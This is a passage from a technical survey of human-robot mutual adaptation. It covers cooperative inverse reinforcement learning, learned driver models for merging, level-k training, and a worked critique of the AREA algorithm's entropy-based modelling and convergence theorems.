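In the table-clearing game, the robot knows the payoffs and the person has to discover them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had already studied the opposite case in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), using a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what produces it. The robot therefore has to infer the goal it already shares with the person.

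Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behaviour, but it assumes that people do a task as well as they can and ignore the learner. This is a poor way to teach, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a watching robot where the spare beans are. If the person knows the robot is learning, it can be worth doing the task slightly worse to show it more.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

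A person working alone would make two of whichever item they value more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot assumes this. On seeing two staples, it estimates that θ is about 0.25 and makes 90 staples. On seeing one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Now consider a person with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples:

| Person makes | Value of these | Robot then makes | Value of these | Total |
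|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that working as if alone is not always the person's best response to a robot that expects the person to work that way.

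Alternating best responses reaches a fixed point here after the person changes their rule once. The robot's first policy is a best response to a person who works as if alone, and the person's best response to that policy is the new rule with the wider middle range. The new rule does not change the robot's policy. When the robot sees two staples, it now estimates θ at about 0.22, but 90 staples is still the best choice. The expected total rises from 69 to 69.27. The gain is small because it comes only from the 11% of cases in which θ is near the middle.

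Because the two share every payoff, neither party's best response can lower the expected total, but they may not reach the best pair of policies. For example, a robot might read the signals backwards, making 90 paperclips when it sees two staples and 90 staples when it sees two paperclips. The person's best response is to use the same backwards code, since the robot's output matters far more than the person's two items, and the robot's best response is then to continue. These policies are also a fixed point, with an expected total of 68.28.

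Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that solving a single planning problem, whose state includes the robot's beliefs about θ, can in principle give the best pair of policies. They assume that the person and the robot agree on their policies beforehand, and leave open how two independent parties would do so.

The paper also tests teaching in simulation, on a map where some places are worth more than others. A demonstrator who acts as if alone goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. One who takes the robot's learning into account visits several good places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, robots did better after the second kind of demonstration. An algorithm produced both kinds, so the result does not show that people would teach this way. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet tested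 the framework on human subjects.

### Learning to merge in traffic

In the paperclip example, the robot can work out how the person will respond. Usually a robot has to learn this from data, and then the choice of human model matters. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared several models on a driving task. A robot car is in the middle lane of three, behind two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. A human driver approaches from behind. The robot does best by merging left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. Waiting for the driver to pass would lose time.

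The drivers in this study were all simulated. Each chose the actions that scored best on a weighted list of aims, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and making progress. The researchers compared two kinds of human model:

- A *black-box* model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan. It includes no assumptions about what drivers want.
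- A *goal-based* model assumes that the driver is pursuing the listed aims and learns only how much weight each one has. Swamy and colleagues call this a "theory of mind".

The researchers first trained both kinds of model on data from a driver alone on the road, then added recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed. The robot learned to merge in front of the driver with the goal-based model but not with the black-box model. In the recordings, the driver made only small adjustments in response to the other car, but to plan the merge, the robot had to predict a large one. As with the simulated helicopter, planning also took the robot into situations unlike those in its data. Swamy and colleagues note that a small error rate in testing can lead to prediction errors that grow with the square of the number of steps predicted.

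The usual remedy is to alternate between collecting data with the current policy and refitting the model to it. The researchers tried this with the black-box model, and the robot still did not improve. Its first model did not predict that drivers would make room, so the robot let them pass. Every new recording then showed a driver passing, and the refitted model again gave the robot no reason to merge. Like the government that never tries low redistribution, the robot never tried the action that could have corrected its model.

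The black-box model succeeded when the researchers added data from the best possible policy, but it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model. A designer who does not yet know the best policy could not collect such data, though Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of human drivers merging in front of each other might serve instead. They also tried a method that learns a driving policy by trial and error without a human model, but it needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed worse.

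The goal-based model had a large advantage in this comparison because its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. Even with data from solitary driving, it gave some weight to avoiding collisions, so it predicted that a driver would brake for a merging car. The researchers say that with a different starting point it might have become stuck, as the black-box model did.

They then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the model's assumptions, for example by adding blind spots or making the driver plan only one step ahead. The robot with the goal-based model usually still did at least as well, but sometimes for the wrong reason. One driver was aggressive and tried to stay ahead of the robot. The model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged. Merging earned more over the whole drive, but a correct prediction would have made it look unattractive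 because the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. The error in the human model cancelled out the error in the planner, though on another task the two might add up.

### Several rounds of adaptation computed in advance

Refitting a model to real people is slow, and a car that experiments in traffic is dangerous, so two projects in 2026 computed several rounds of mutual adaptation before the robot interacted with anyone. Both use *level-k reasoning*, in which a level-0 agent ignores its partner and an agent at each higher level gives the best response to the level below.

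Suppose a person and a robot should together push with a force of 1, and both want to minimise the squared shortfall plus the squares of their own two forces. Starting from a person who ignores the robot, the successive best responses are:

| Step | Force |
|---|---|
| Person, ignoring the robot | 0.5 |
| Robot, responding to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Person, responding to 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Robot, responding to 0.375 | 0.3125 |
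| Limit for both | 0.333 |

The limit is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither the robot nor the person can do better by changing alone. From 2023, laboratory experiments tested whether real people reach such points. A robot that assumes the person has reached the limit will do slightly worse if the person is still at an earlier step. For example, if the person pushes with 0.5, the total cost is 0.389 when the robot pushes with the limit value of 0.333, and 0.375 when it pushes with 0.25.

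Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, therefore have the robot estimate the person's level while they work together. Their program first computes policies at five levels for each party. During the task, it predicts how the system would move under each of the five human policies and compares these predictions with what happens. It assigns the highest probabilities to the policies that predict best, and every 0.06 seconds the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

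On a benchmark control problem, the cost was 40.1% lower than for a robot that responded only to the most likely level, and 27.5% lower than for one that averaged its stored responses to all five levels. The reduction came from the robot's effort, which was 26 units, against 182 and 122 for the alternatives. The person's effort was 4% and 8% higher. The comparison used one starting position and simulated people, who drew their actions from the same five policies that the program was choosing among. The result therefore shows that the method can identify a person who fits one of its models, but not how it would perform with someone who fits none.

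Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, address a different problem. Two learning programs that train together can develop private signals, such as an otherwise meaningless movement that stands for a particular choice. They then cooperate well with each other but badly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must agree on one of three recipes without communicating.

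The method trains one level at a time and keeps the lower levels frozen. Level-0 players follow fixed strategies. Level-1 players train with them and learn to wait until they can see which recipe their partner has chosen. The robot trains at level 2 with a range of these level-1 players. Since its partners tend to wait, it learns to commit to a recipe first.

The researchers tested the robot with eight simulated partners that adapted to it and that it had not trained with. In rounds of five games, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative. In rounds of 25 games, its success rates with the eight partners average 98%, although the paper's text gives 93.5%. The same alternative averaged 64.5%. Robots trained by the other methods often kept switching recipes as their partners switched too.

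*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, proves that this kind of training does not produce private signals. A private signal works only with a partner who shares it. If the level-0 players have none, a level-1 player that relied on one would do badly with them, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy at every level, and that some single policy does as well as possible with every partner from the level below.

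This rules out one cause of failure but does not guarantee success with people. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Nested training avoids that result by assuming that partners adapt as level-1 players do. The researchers acknowledge that people may adapt differently or reason at a higher level than their model allows. In a test reported in their longer paper, 25 people completed the task more often with the nested-trained robot than with the alternatives and found it more responsive.

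## An algorithm that alternates between modelling people and choosing a policy, 2019

The robots in the last section used human models built for particular tasks, such as carrying a table or merging in traffic. Zheng and de Veciana wanted a method for any repeated interaction between people and a machine, from teaching to online advertising. Their Alternating Reward-Entropy Ascent (AREA) algorithm alternates between two steps that both use *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. It chooses the most unpredictable human model that fits the data, then a machine policy that is also kept unpredictable, even though this reduces the reward somewhat.

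### Interactions as turn-taking

An interaction lasts *T* steps. At each step the machine acts and then the person responds, each choosing from a fixed list of actions that can include doing nothing. The machine policy *Q* gives the probability of each machine action *m*ₜ, given everything that has happened so far. The human model *P* gives the probability of each response *h*ₜ, given the same history and the machine's latest action. The probability of a whole interaction is the product of a human part and a machine part:

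probability of *h* and *m* = *P*(*h* ‖ *m*) × *Q*(*m* ‖ *h*), where

*P*(*h* ‖ *m*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*h*ₜ | *h*₁…*h*ₜ₋₁, *m*₁…*m*ₜ) and

*Q*(*m* ‖ *h*) = ∏ₜ *Q*(*m*ₜ | *h*₁…*h*ₜ₋₁, *m*₁…*m*ₜ₋₁).

The symbol ∏ₜ means that the terms for all steps are multiplied together. The double bar means that each term depends only on the past.

The engineer knows *Q*, because it is the machine's own program, but has to estimate *P*. Counting how often people choose each action after each possible history is infeasible, because with six actions on each side and 30 steps, about 8 × 10⁴⁵ histories could precede the person's last move.

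### Estimating how people respond

AREA summarises the data with a few averages instead. The engineer chooses some *features*, which are numbers calculated from the record of an interaction, such as how many times the person followed the machine's suggestion. The machine then interacts with people under policy *Q*, and the engineer averages each feature over those interactions. Many human models would produce the same averages, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing among them.

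Zheng and de Veciana took their rule from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Under the older principle of maximum entropy, a statistician picks the "least committed" of the probability distributions that fit the known facts, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Ziebart and colleagues extended this to interactions by using *causal entropy*, the sum of the uncertainty about each human action given only what had happened by then:

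causal entropy = E[−log *P*(*h* ‖ *m*)] = ∑ₜ H(*h*ₜ | *h*₁…*h*ₜ₋₁, *m*₁…*m*ₜ).

Here H is the entropy of a single action, and E is the average over interactions between a person who follows *P* and a machine that follows *Q*. AREA's estimation step solves this problem:

choose *P* to maximise E[−log *P*(*h* ‖ *m*)], subject to E[features] = the averages measured under *Q*.

*Q* determines both how much each situation counts towards the entropy and which averages the model has to match.

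Suppose a navigation app recommends either the main road or a side road for each trip, and drivers follow 90% of main-road recommendations and 50% of side-road ones. The engineer does not know these rates and uses a single feature, whether the driver followed the recommendation. If the app recommends each road half the time, drivers follow 70% of recommendations overall. Rates of 90% and 50% fit this average, as do 50% and 90%, or 70% for both. The last pair has the highest causal entropy (0.61, against 0.51 for the other two, using natural logarithms), so the estimate is that drivers follow any recommendation 70% of the time.

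If the app had recommended the side road on 80% of trips, drivers would have followed only 58% of recommendations, and the estimate would have been 58% for both roads. This is a coverage effect, in which the human model changes with the policy even though the drivers behave as before. If the app never recommended the side road, how drivers would respond to that recommendation would affect neither the entropy nor the constraint.

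Ordinary entropy is unsuitable here because the machine's later actions can reveal what the person did earlier. Suppose the app displays "rerouting" whenever a driver leaves the recommended road. The full record of messages reveals every wrong turn, so the turns have no entropy once the messages are known, even though the messages came too late to predict them. Causal entropy leaves out this later information. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a different problem with maximising the entropy of the whole record, which is that it favours actions with uncertain consequences. In AREA, this would credit the human model with unpredictability that comes from the machine.

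### The best worst-case prediction

Ziebart and colleagues proved that maximising causal entropy gives the safest model for prediction, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error. They measured error by *log loss*, which is −log of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. The worst case covers every human response rule that fits the measured averages.

In the navigation example, the average losses are as follows:

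| Human model: chance of following main-road and side-road advice | Loss if the true rates are 90% and 50% | Loss if the true rates are 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The second model does better if it is right, but the engineer cannot tell from the data whether it is. The first model has the same loss under every response rule that fits the data.

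This guarantee applies only to predictions made under the policy that produced the data, so it does not cover the policy that the machine adopts next. If the app later recommends the side road on 69% of trips, drivers will follow 62% of recommendations, and the first model's average loss will rise to 0.68.

Ziebart and colleagues originally used the method to infer the goals of someone acting in a known environment. In one test, they had five recordings of a pilot trying to hover a simulated helicopter but sometimes making random errors. A controller built from their estimate of the pilot's goals flew at least as well as the pilot had. Another method, which looked for goals that would make the recorded flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no such goals existed.

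In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart (2013) estimated an unknown system from data gathered under a known control policy. AREA's estimation step does the same, with a person as the unknown system. Chen and Ziebart also warned that too many features make the model overfit a small dataset, while too few make it predict poorly.

### Fitting the model

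The solution has a simple form when each feature is a sum of separate amounts for each step and the machine's actions do not depend on what the person has done. The probability of a response is then

*P*(*h*ₜ | *m*ₜ) ∝ exp(λ · *f*ₜ(*h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)),

where *f*ₜ is what each feature gains at that step and λ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The symbol ∝ means that the program divides these values by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. To find the weights, the program compares the averages that the model predicts with the measured ones, raises the weight of any feature that the model predicts too low, lowers the weight of any that it predicts too high, and repeats. In the navigation example, it stops at a weight of 0.85 for following the advice, because exp(0.85) is about 2.33, the ratio of 70% to 30%.

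For other features and policies, the program works backwards from the last step, and the probability of a response also depends on what the machine is likely to do next. The computation grows exponentially with the length of the interaction and can become impractical. Zheng and de Veciana allow only two kinds of feature, so that the computation grows only as a power of the interaction's length. One kind is the sum of separate steps just described. The other, which they call path-based, records whether one particular sequence of actions occurred from start to finish. An advertiser could represent some long-term memory by using path-based features for a few sequences that often lead to a sale.

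### Choosing an unpredictable policy

The second step uses the estimated human model to choose a policy. The engineer supplies a reward *r* for each possible interaction, and the program solves

choose *Q* to maximise E[−log *Q*(*m* ‖ *h*)] + γ E[*r*].

The first term is the causal entropy of the machine's own actions. The number γ sets how much reward counts relative to entropy. The solution gives each action a probability that rises with its expected results:

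*Q*(*m*ₜ | past) ∝ exp(γ × expected reward + expected entropy of the machine's later actions).

This is called a *softmax* rule. Suppose the app's operator wants more drivers to take the side road and sets a reward of 1 for each driver who does. Under the human model in which drivers follow either recommendation 70% of the time, recommending the side road has an expected reward of 0.7, and recommending the main road has one of 0.3. The app then recommends the side road on 69% of trips with γ = 2 and on 98% with γ = 10.

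Economists use the same formula to describe people's choices. In their version, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each person always chooses the best option, but the choice looks random because the observer can't see everything that makes it best. In AREA's second step, the machine's choice is actually random.

Zheng and de Veciana give several reasons for accepting less reward in return for randomness, the first of which is robustness to errors in the human model. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the order is due to chance. A policy that always takes the higher estimate would switch completely if new data reversed the order, but with γ = 2 the softmax rule would only lower the first action's probability from 51% to 49%. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) later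 proved that maximising reward plus entropy protects against some changes in the rewards.

Randomness can also do harm when a task requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two routes. On the first, the machine earns 1 if its next action falls within a particular tenth of the possible range, and otherwise loses 20. On the second, it loses 1 whatever it does. When entropy and reward have equal weight, the machine favours the second route because it can act randomly there. In another test, a learning program that maximises entropy always failed to steer a simulated quadrotor along a path under realistic physics, while a standard program without that objective succeeded. In AREA, a larger γ would reduce this risk but also make the policy less varied.

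A second reason is exploration. The softmax rule gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the machine keeps collecting data on how people respond to each one. But that chance depends on the action's expected results, not on how much is known about people's responses to it. If an early error makes an action look bad, the machine may collect little of the data that would correct the error.

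Zheng and de Veciana also suggest that people may lose interest in a machine that is too predictable, and that some randomness in placing advertisements could be fairer to advertisers. They cite a psychology book for the first claim but do not test it, and their simulations do not allow the synthetic people to lose interest.

### The two steps in sequence

AREA starts with a default policy *Q*₀, such as choosing actions at random. The machine uses it with people, and the engineer estimates a human model *P*₀ from the results. The program then chooses a policy *Q*₁ against *P*₀, the machine collects new data under *Q*₁, and the engineer estimates *P*₁. The sequence is therefore

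*Q*₀ → *P*₀ → *Q*₁ → *P*₁ → …

With γ = 2 and only one feature, the navigation app goes through these rounds:

| Round | Policy: share of recommendations for the side road | Human model: chance that a driver follows any recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| Limit | 64% | 64% |

The true rates are 90% and 50% throughout. If the program were given them, it would recommend the side road on 69% of trips. It chooses this policy in round 1 only because the errors in the first human model cancel out, and then moves away from it. The heater in the control-engineering example left its best setting in a similar way.

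A second feature would solve the problem in this example. Zheng and de Veciana recommend always including the reward as a feature, which here means also counting how many drivers take the side road. Only one pair of rates fits both averages, 90% and 50%, so the program would choose 69% in round 1 and stay there. But real interactions have many more unknowns than features, and the convergence theorem for the general case needs an extra constraint in the estimation step.

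Each new human model uses only the data gathered under the latest policy. Chen and Ziebart's version can also use data from earlier policies, after adjusting for how likely each recorded sequence would be under the current policy. Ross and Bagnell's method for the helicopter also kept the data from every round.

AREA assumes that the true human response rule is the same in every round, so it handles coverage effects and reactions during an interaction, but not lasting adaptation. For example, it cannot represent a driver who ignores the app on Tuesday because of a bad detour on Monday. An engineer could treat a year of trips as one long interaction, but each driver would then supply only one example a year.

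*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a more recent method for chatbots that also fits a model of people and then uses it to choose a policy. The method adjusts a simulated user to match real ones, freezes it, and trains the chatbot in full conversations with it. The chatbot can then learn to recover from its own mistakes, which it could not learn from fixed transcripts of other conversations. The simulated user's response rule also stays fixed during this training.

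### Tests on synthetic people

Zheng and de Veciana tested AREA on a simulated person, using a model of human decision-making published by psychologists in 2001. The person has a running total for each possible action. At each step, every total loses a tenth of its value and a further amount that depends on the other totals. The total for the action that the machine suggests gains 0.4, and every total changes by a random amount, typically about 0.3. The person then takes the action with the highest total. Suggestions can therefore influence several later choices, but the totals start at zero in each new interaction.

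The first test had six actions and 30 steps, with γ = 2. The stated aim was to make the person choose action 1 at every fifth step and avoid it at all other steps. The engineer's three features were the reward, the number of times the person followed a suggestion, and a version of this count that gave every fifth step four times the weight of the others.

The combined score for entropy and reward levelled off almost immediately, but it kept varying from round to round when the researchers estimated the averages from 100 or fewer interactions per round.

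The speed is less impressive given how simple the policy was. All three features are sums over separate steps, and Zheng and de Veciana prove that the machine's choices then do not depend on anything that has happened in the interaction. The fitted human model also responds only to the latest suggestion. The synthetic person has a memory, but neither step of the algorithm used it.

The reward was also easier to earn than the stated aim implies. According to the published formula, the machine earns a point whenever the person avoids action 1, except at every fifth step, where it earns nothing whatever the person does. At those steps, the softmax rule makes the machine choose completely at random, so it does nothing to bring the person back to action 1. At the other 24 steps, the formula treats actions 2 to 6 alike, so the policy only has to set how much less often to suggest action 1. Even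 random suggestions would earn about 20 of the 24 possible points, because a person who favours no action avoids action 1 five times out of six.

The second test compared AREA with *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a model of the person. (The *Q* in its name is unrelated to the policy *Q*.) Q-learning keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation and updates the scores as rewards come in. To keep this table small, the researchers reduced the test to three actions and 20 steps. They also raised γ to 4 to give reward more weight. Each method had 100 interactions with the synthetic person, which AREA used in ten rounds of ten. On average over five runs, AREA earned more reward than Q-learning and its policy was more random.

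AREA had an easier learning problem than Q-learning. It had to estimate only three averages, and the researchers had chosen features that reflect how the synthetic person works, since the person tends to follow suggestions. Q-learning had to fill a table of about 500 scores. In 100 interactions it made 2,000 updates, or about four per score, and each update moved a score only a tenth of the way towards its new estimate. Its results got worse when it took more of the history into account, because that made the table larger.

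The researchers also chose how randomly Q-learning acted so that its reward would be comparable to AREA's after 100 interactions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly each method learned than of the reward each could eventually reach. This choice also partly explains the difference in randomness.

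## What the 2019 algorithm's convergence theorems prove

Zheng and de Veciana prove several theorems about whether AREA's rounds of modelling and optimising settle and, in one case, how good the final policy is. All the theorems assume that the human response rule never changes and that the program measures the averages of its features exactly, as if it had unlimited data in every round.

A very short interaction is enough to test most of these theorems. Suppose a fitness app sends each user one of two prompts, *a* or *b*, and earns a reward of 1 if the user then exercises. Prompt *a* succeeds 90% of the time and prompt *b* 10%. γ, which sets how much reward counts relative to randomness, is 2. If the app knew the two success rates, under the softmax rule it would send *a* with probability exp(1.8)/(exp(1.8) + exp(0.2)), or about 83%, and about 77% of its prompts would succeed.

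### Features that can represent how people behave

Theorem 8, the strongest result, proves that AREA settles after one iteration if its features can represent the true human response rule. AREA chooses its human model from a family with one adjustable weight per feature, and the true rule must belong to that family. In the fitness example, the engineer could count successes after *a* and successes after *b* as separate features. The family would then include every pair of success rates. The first fit gives 90% and 10%, the program sends *a* 83% of the time, and the second fit gives the same rates.

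The family of rules can depend on the machine's policy, because the fitted probability of a response may take into account what the machine is likely to do next. The theorem therefore requires the family to contain the true rule under both the initial policy and the policy that is best against the true rule. If the family contained it only under the initial policy, the program would find the true rule, choose the right policy, and then fit a wrong model to the new data.

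Zheng and de Veciana point out that a finite set of features can always represent the true rule if every human and machine action always has some chance of occurring. One feature for each complete sequence of actions would be enough, but a long interaction has too many possible sequences for such a set to be usable. When the features can represent the true rule, the engineer has little need to alternate, since the first round of data already gives that rule.

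Theorem 6 reaches the same conclusion from a weaker requirement, but only for one kind of reward. The machine must earn its reward from a single sequence of actions, and the features must count how often each stage of that sequence occurs. Suppose an online shop earns a reward only if it shows an advert, the visitor clicks, it offers a discount, and the visitor buys. At first, the shop randomly shows the advert on half of visits and offers the discount to half of the visitors who click. If 10% of visits include the advert and a click, visitors click on 20% of adverts. If 1% of visits end in a purchase after all these steps, visitors who have clicked and received the discount buy 20% of the time.

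The program needs only these two rates, because every other sequence earns nothing. Its model can be wrong about everything else visitors do, and the policy will still stop changing after one iteration.

### A model with one feature too few

Suppose the engineer of the fitness app instead uses a single feature, the overall success rate, and the app starts by sending *a* 80% of the time. The rounds go as follows:

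| Round | Share of prompts that are *a* | Real success rate | Success rate the fitted model gives each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Among models with an average success rate of 74%, the most unpredictable one assigns that rate to both prompts. Because the predicted rates are equal, the program sends each prompt half the time, and the actual success rate falls to 50%. The refitted model matches this new average exactly, and the loop stops. If the features had distinguished the prompts, the success rate would have been 77%.

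More exploration would not help, because the app now sends both prompts equally often and the engineer loses the useful information by taking a single average. In the logs, one prompt works nine times as often as the other. By contrast, the government in a self-confirming equilibrium never tried the policy that would have corrected its beliefs.

### A constraint that keeps the score from falling

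For cases where the features are too few, Zheng and de Veciana add a constraint to the estimation step. It uses the same score that the machine maximises when it chooses a policy:

*S*(*P*, *Q*) = E[−log *Q*(*m* ‖ *h*)] + γE[*r*],

where the averages are over interactions between people who follow the model *P* and a machine that follows the policy *Q*. Let *L*ₙ be the score of the policy in round *n* against the model fitted to that policy's own data, so that *L*ₙ = *S*(*P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ). The added constraint is that the new human model must give the new policy at least as high a score as the old model predicted for it.

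Theorem 7 states that, with this constraint, *L* never falls from one round to the next and therefore converges. The proof is a chain of three steps:

*L*ₙ₊₁ = *S*(*P*ₙ₊₁, *Q*ₙ₊₁) ≥ *S*(*P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ₊₁) ≥ *S*(*P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ) = *L*ₙ.

1. The first inequality is the added constraint.
2. The second holds because the machine chose *Q*ₙ₊₁ as the best policy against *P*ₙ, so no other policy, including the previous one, can score higher against that model.
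3. The final equality is the definition of *L*ₙ.

The entropy and the reward both have upper bounds, so *L* does too, and a sequence that never decreases and has an upper bound must converge.

Without the constraint, nothing justifies the first step of the chain. The estimation step maximises the unpredictability of people's actions, which is a different objective from the machine's. A better fit to new data can also reveal that the new policy is worse than the old one. This happens in the fitness example. The initial policy has *L* = 0.50 + 2 × 0.74 = 1.98. The model predicts that the 50/50 policy will score 0.69 + 2 × 0.74 = 2.17, but it actually scores 0.69 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.69. The second step of the chain holds because 2.17 is more than 1.98, but the first fails because 1.69 is less than 2.17.

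### When no model satisfies the constraint

The proof covers only rounds in which some human model meets all the requirements. In ordinary maximum-entropy estimation, such a model always exists, because the true response rule always matches the measured averages. The added constraint can exclude the true rule, so a suitable model is no longer guaranteed.

How often this happens is easiest to see in a case that Zheng and de Veciana treat separately, in which the reward is one of the matched features and all features are sums over time steps. Since the machine's choices then do not depend on what the person has done, the entropy of its policy is the same under every human model and cancels from both sides of the constraint:

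*S*(*P*, *Q*ₙ₊₁) ≥ *S*(*P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ₊₁)

becomes

reward of *Q*ₙ₊₁ under *P* ≥ reward of *Q*ₙ₊₁ under *P*ₙ.

Since the reward is a matched feature, any acceptable *P* must reproduce the real average reward. The constraint is therefore equivalent to

real reward of the new policy ≥ reward that the old model predicted for it.

The new model *P* no longer appears in this condition. If the real reward is high enough, every model that matches the averages satisfies the constraint, so adding the constraint changes nothing. If the real reward is too low, no model satisfies it. In the fitness example, the condition is 0.5 ≥ 0.74, which is false, so Theorem 7 does not apply.

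The paper's own simulations belong to this case, where limited data would cause a further problem. The real and predicted rewards are equal at a fixed point, so once the policy has nearly settled, chance alone would put the measured reward below the prediction in about half of the rounds. Zheng and de Veciana do not specify what the program should do when the fit has no solution.

An engineer could leave the reward out of the features to make the constraint easier to satisfy, but *L* would then be only a prediction of the policy's score. Suppose both prompts succeed 10% of the time and the engineer measures nothing about success. The most unpredictable model gives each prompt a 50% success rate, and the app sends each half the time. *L* is 1.69 in every round and the constraint always holds, but the policy's real score is 0.89. The constraint also rules out the true response rule, because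 a model with a 10% success rate would lower the predicted score.

Ziebart and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2010, when they estimated the behaviour of several players in a game by updating one player at a time. A player's observed averages might be impossible to reproduce given the current estimates of the other players. The researchers replaced the observed averages with ones recalculated under the current estimates, and accepted that the resulting policies might not be optimal.

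In AREA's case, the engineer could measure *L* directly and reject any new policy that lowers it. The fitness app would then keep sending *a* 80% of the time, with an *L* of 1.980. This is close to the best possible value of 1.984, but only because the app happened to start near the best policy. If it had started by sending *a* 20% of the time, the model would have predicted a 26% success rate, and the 50/50 policy's real rate of 50% would have exceeded this. The constraint of Theorem 7 would have held, and *L* would have risen from 1.02 to 1.69. The app would have stopped there, with a success rate of 50%, even though the theorem applied in full.

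### From a stable score to a fixed point

A score can converge while the policy keeps changing. Theorem 9 rules out most ways this could happen. Under the theorem, *L* converges to the score of a fixed point, and every *limit point* of the sequence is a fixed point with that score. A limit point is a value the sequence keeps returning to, each time coming closer.

The proof uses a general theorem by Willard Zangwill about procedures that repeatedly update a point. As set out in *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update* (2019), it has three conditions:

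- All the points lie in a region that is bounded and includes its boundary.
- The update is *closed* outside the set of solutions, which for an ordinary single-valued update roughly means that it has no jumps there.
- A continuous score rises with every update from a point that is not a solution, and never falls with an update from a solution.

Zheng and de Veciana take AREA's fixed points as the solutions. They show that *L* rises strictly whenever the policy changes, because the machine's optimisation problem has only one best answer. Their proof does not check the second condition, although the theorem can fail without it. For example, a rule might move any number below 1 halfway towards 1, but move 1 itself to 2 and leave 2 unchanged. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, rising at every step and approaching 1, which is not a fixed point. The condition needs to be checked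 for AREA because a small change in its policy can turn a fitting problem that has a solution into one that has none.

If all the conditions hold, AREA cannot alternate between helping in one round and withdrawing in the next, as the assistant did when β was −1, because *L* would have to rise at every switch and yet return to the same value. The policy could still drift among several fixed points with equal scores, since Zangwill's theorem does not guarantee that the sequence approaches a single one.

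Zangwill's theorem also underlies the convergence proof for expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting statistical models to incomplete data. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) stresses that this method, too, does not generally find the best solution overall. It is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero. AREA's guarantee is weaker, because its fixed points need not be stationary points of the real score.

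### Why the real score can still have a slope

In the fitness example, let *x* be the share of prompts that are *a*. The real score is

*L*(*x*) = entropy of the policy + 2 × (0.1 + 0.8*x*).

At the fixed point, where *x* = 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum, so its slope is zero. The reward term has a slope of 1.6, so sending *a* one percentage point more often would raise the score by about 0.016. The program does not make this change because its model predicts that both prompts work equally well.

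In general, a change of policy affects *L* in two ways:

slope of *L* = slope with the human model held fixed + effect through the change in the fitted model.

At a fixed point the first part is zero, because the machine has already chosen the best policy for the current model. The machine's step ignores the second part. Zheng and de Veciana calculate the second part for the case where the reward is a matched feature and all features are sums over time steps. For each possible interaction, it is γ times the reward times the difference between the true and modelled probability of the person's responses. For prompt *a* it is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, and for prompt *b* it is 2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.8. Moving probability from *b* to *a* therefore raises *L* at a rate of 1.6.

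The heater in the control-engineering example stopped at the wrong setting for the same reason.

### How far a fixed point can be from the best policy

Theorem 11 is the only one of these theorems that limits how much worse AREA's final policy can be than the best one. It applies to the case just described and states that

*L*(*Q*\*) − *L*∞ ≤ γ²|*M*|²ᵀ*r*max.

Here *Q*\* is the policy with the highest real score, *L*∞ is the value AREA's score converges to, |*M*| is the number of machine actions, *T* is the number of steps, and *r*max is the largest possible reward.

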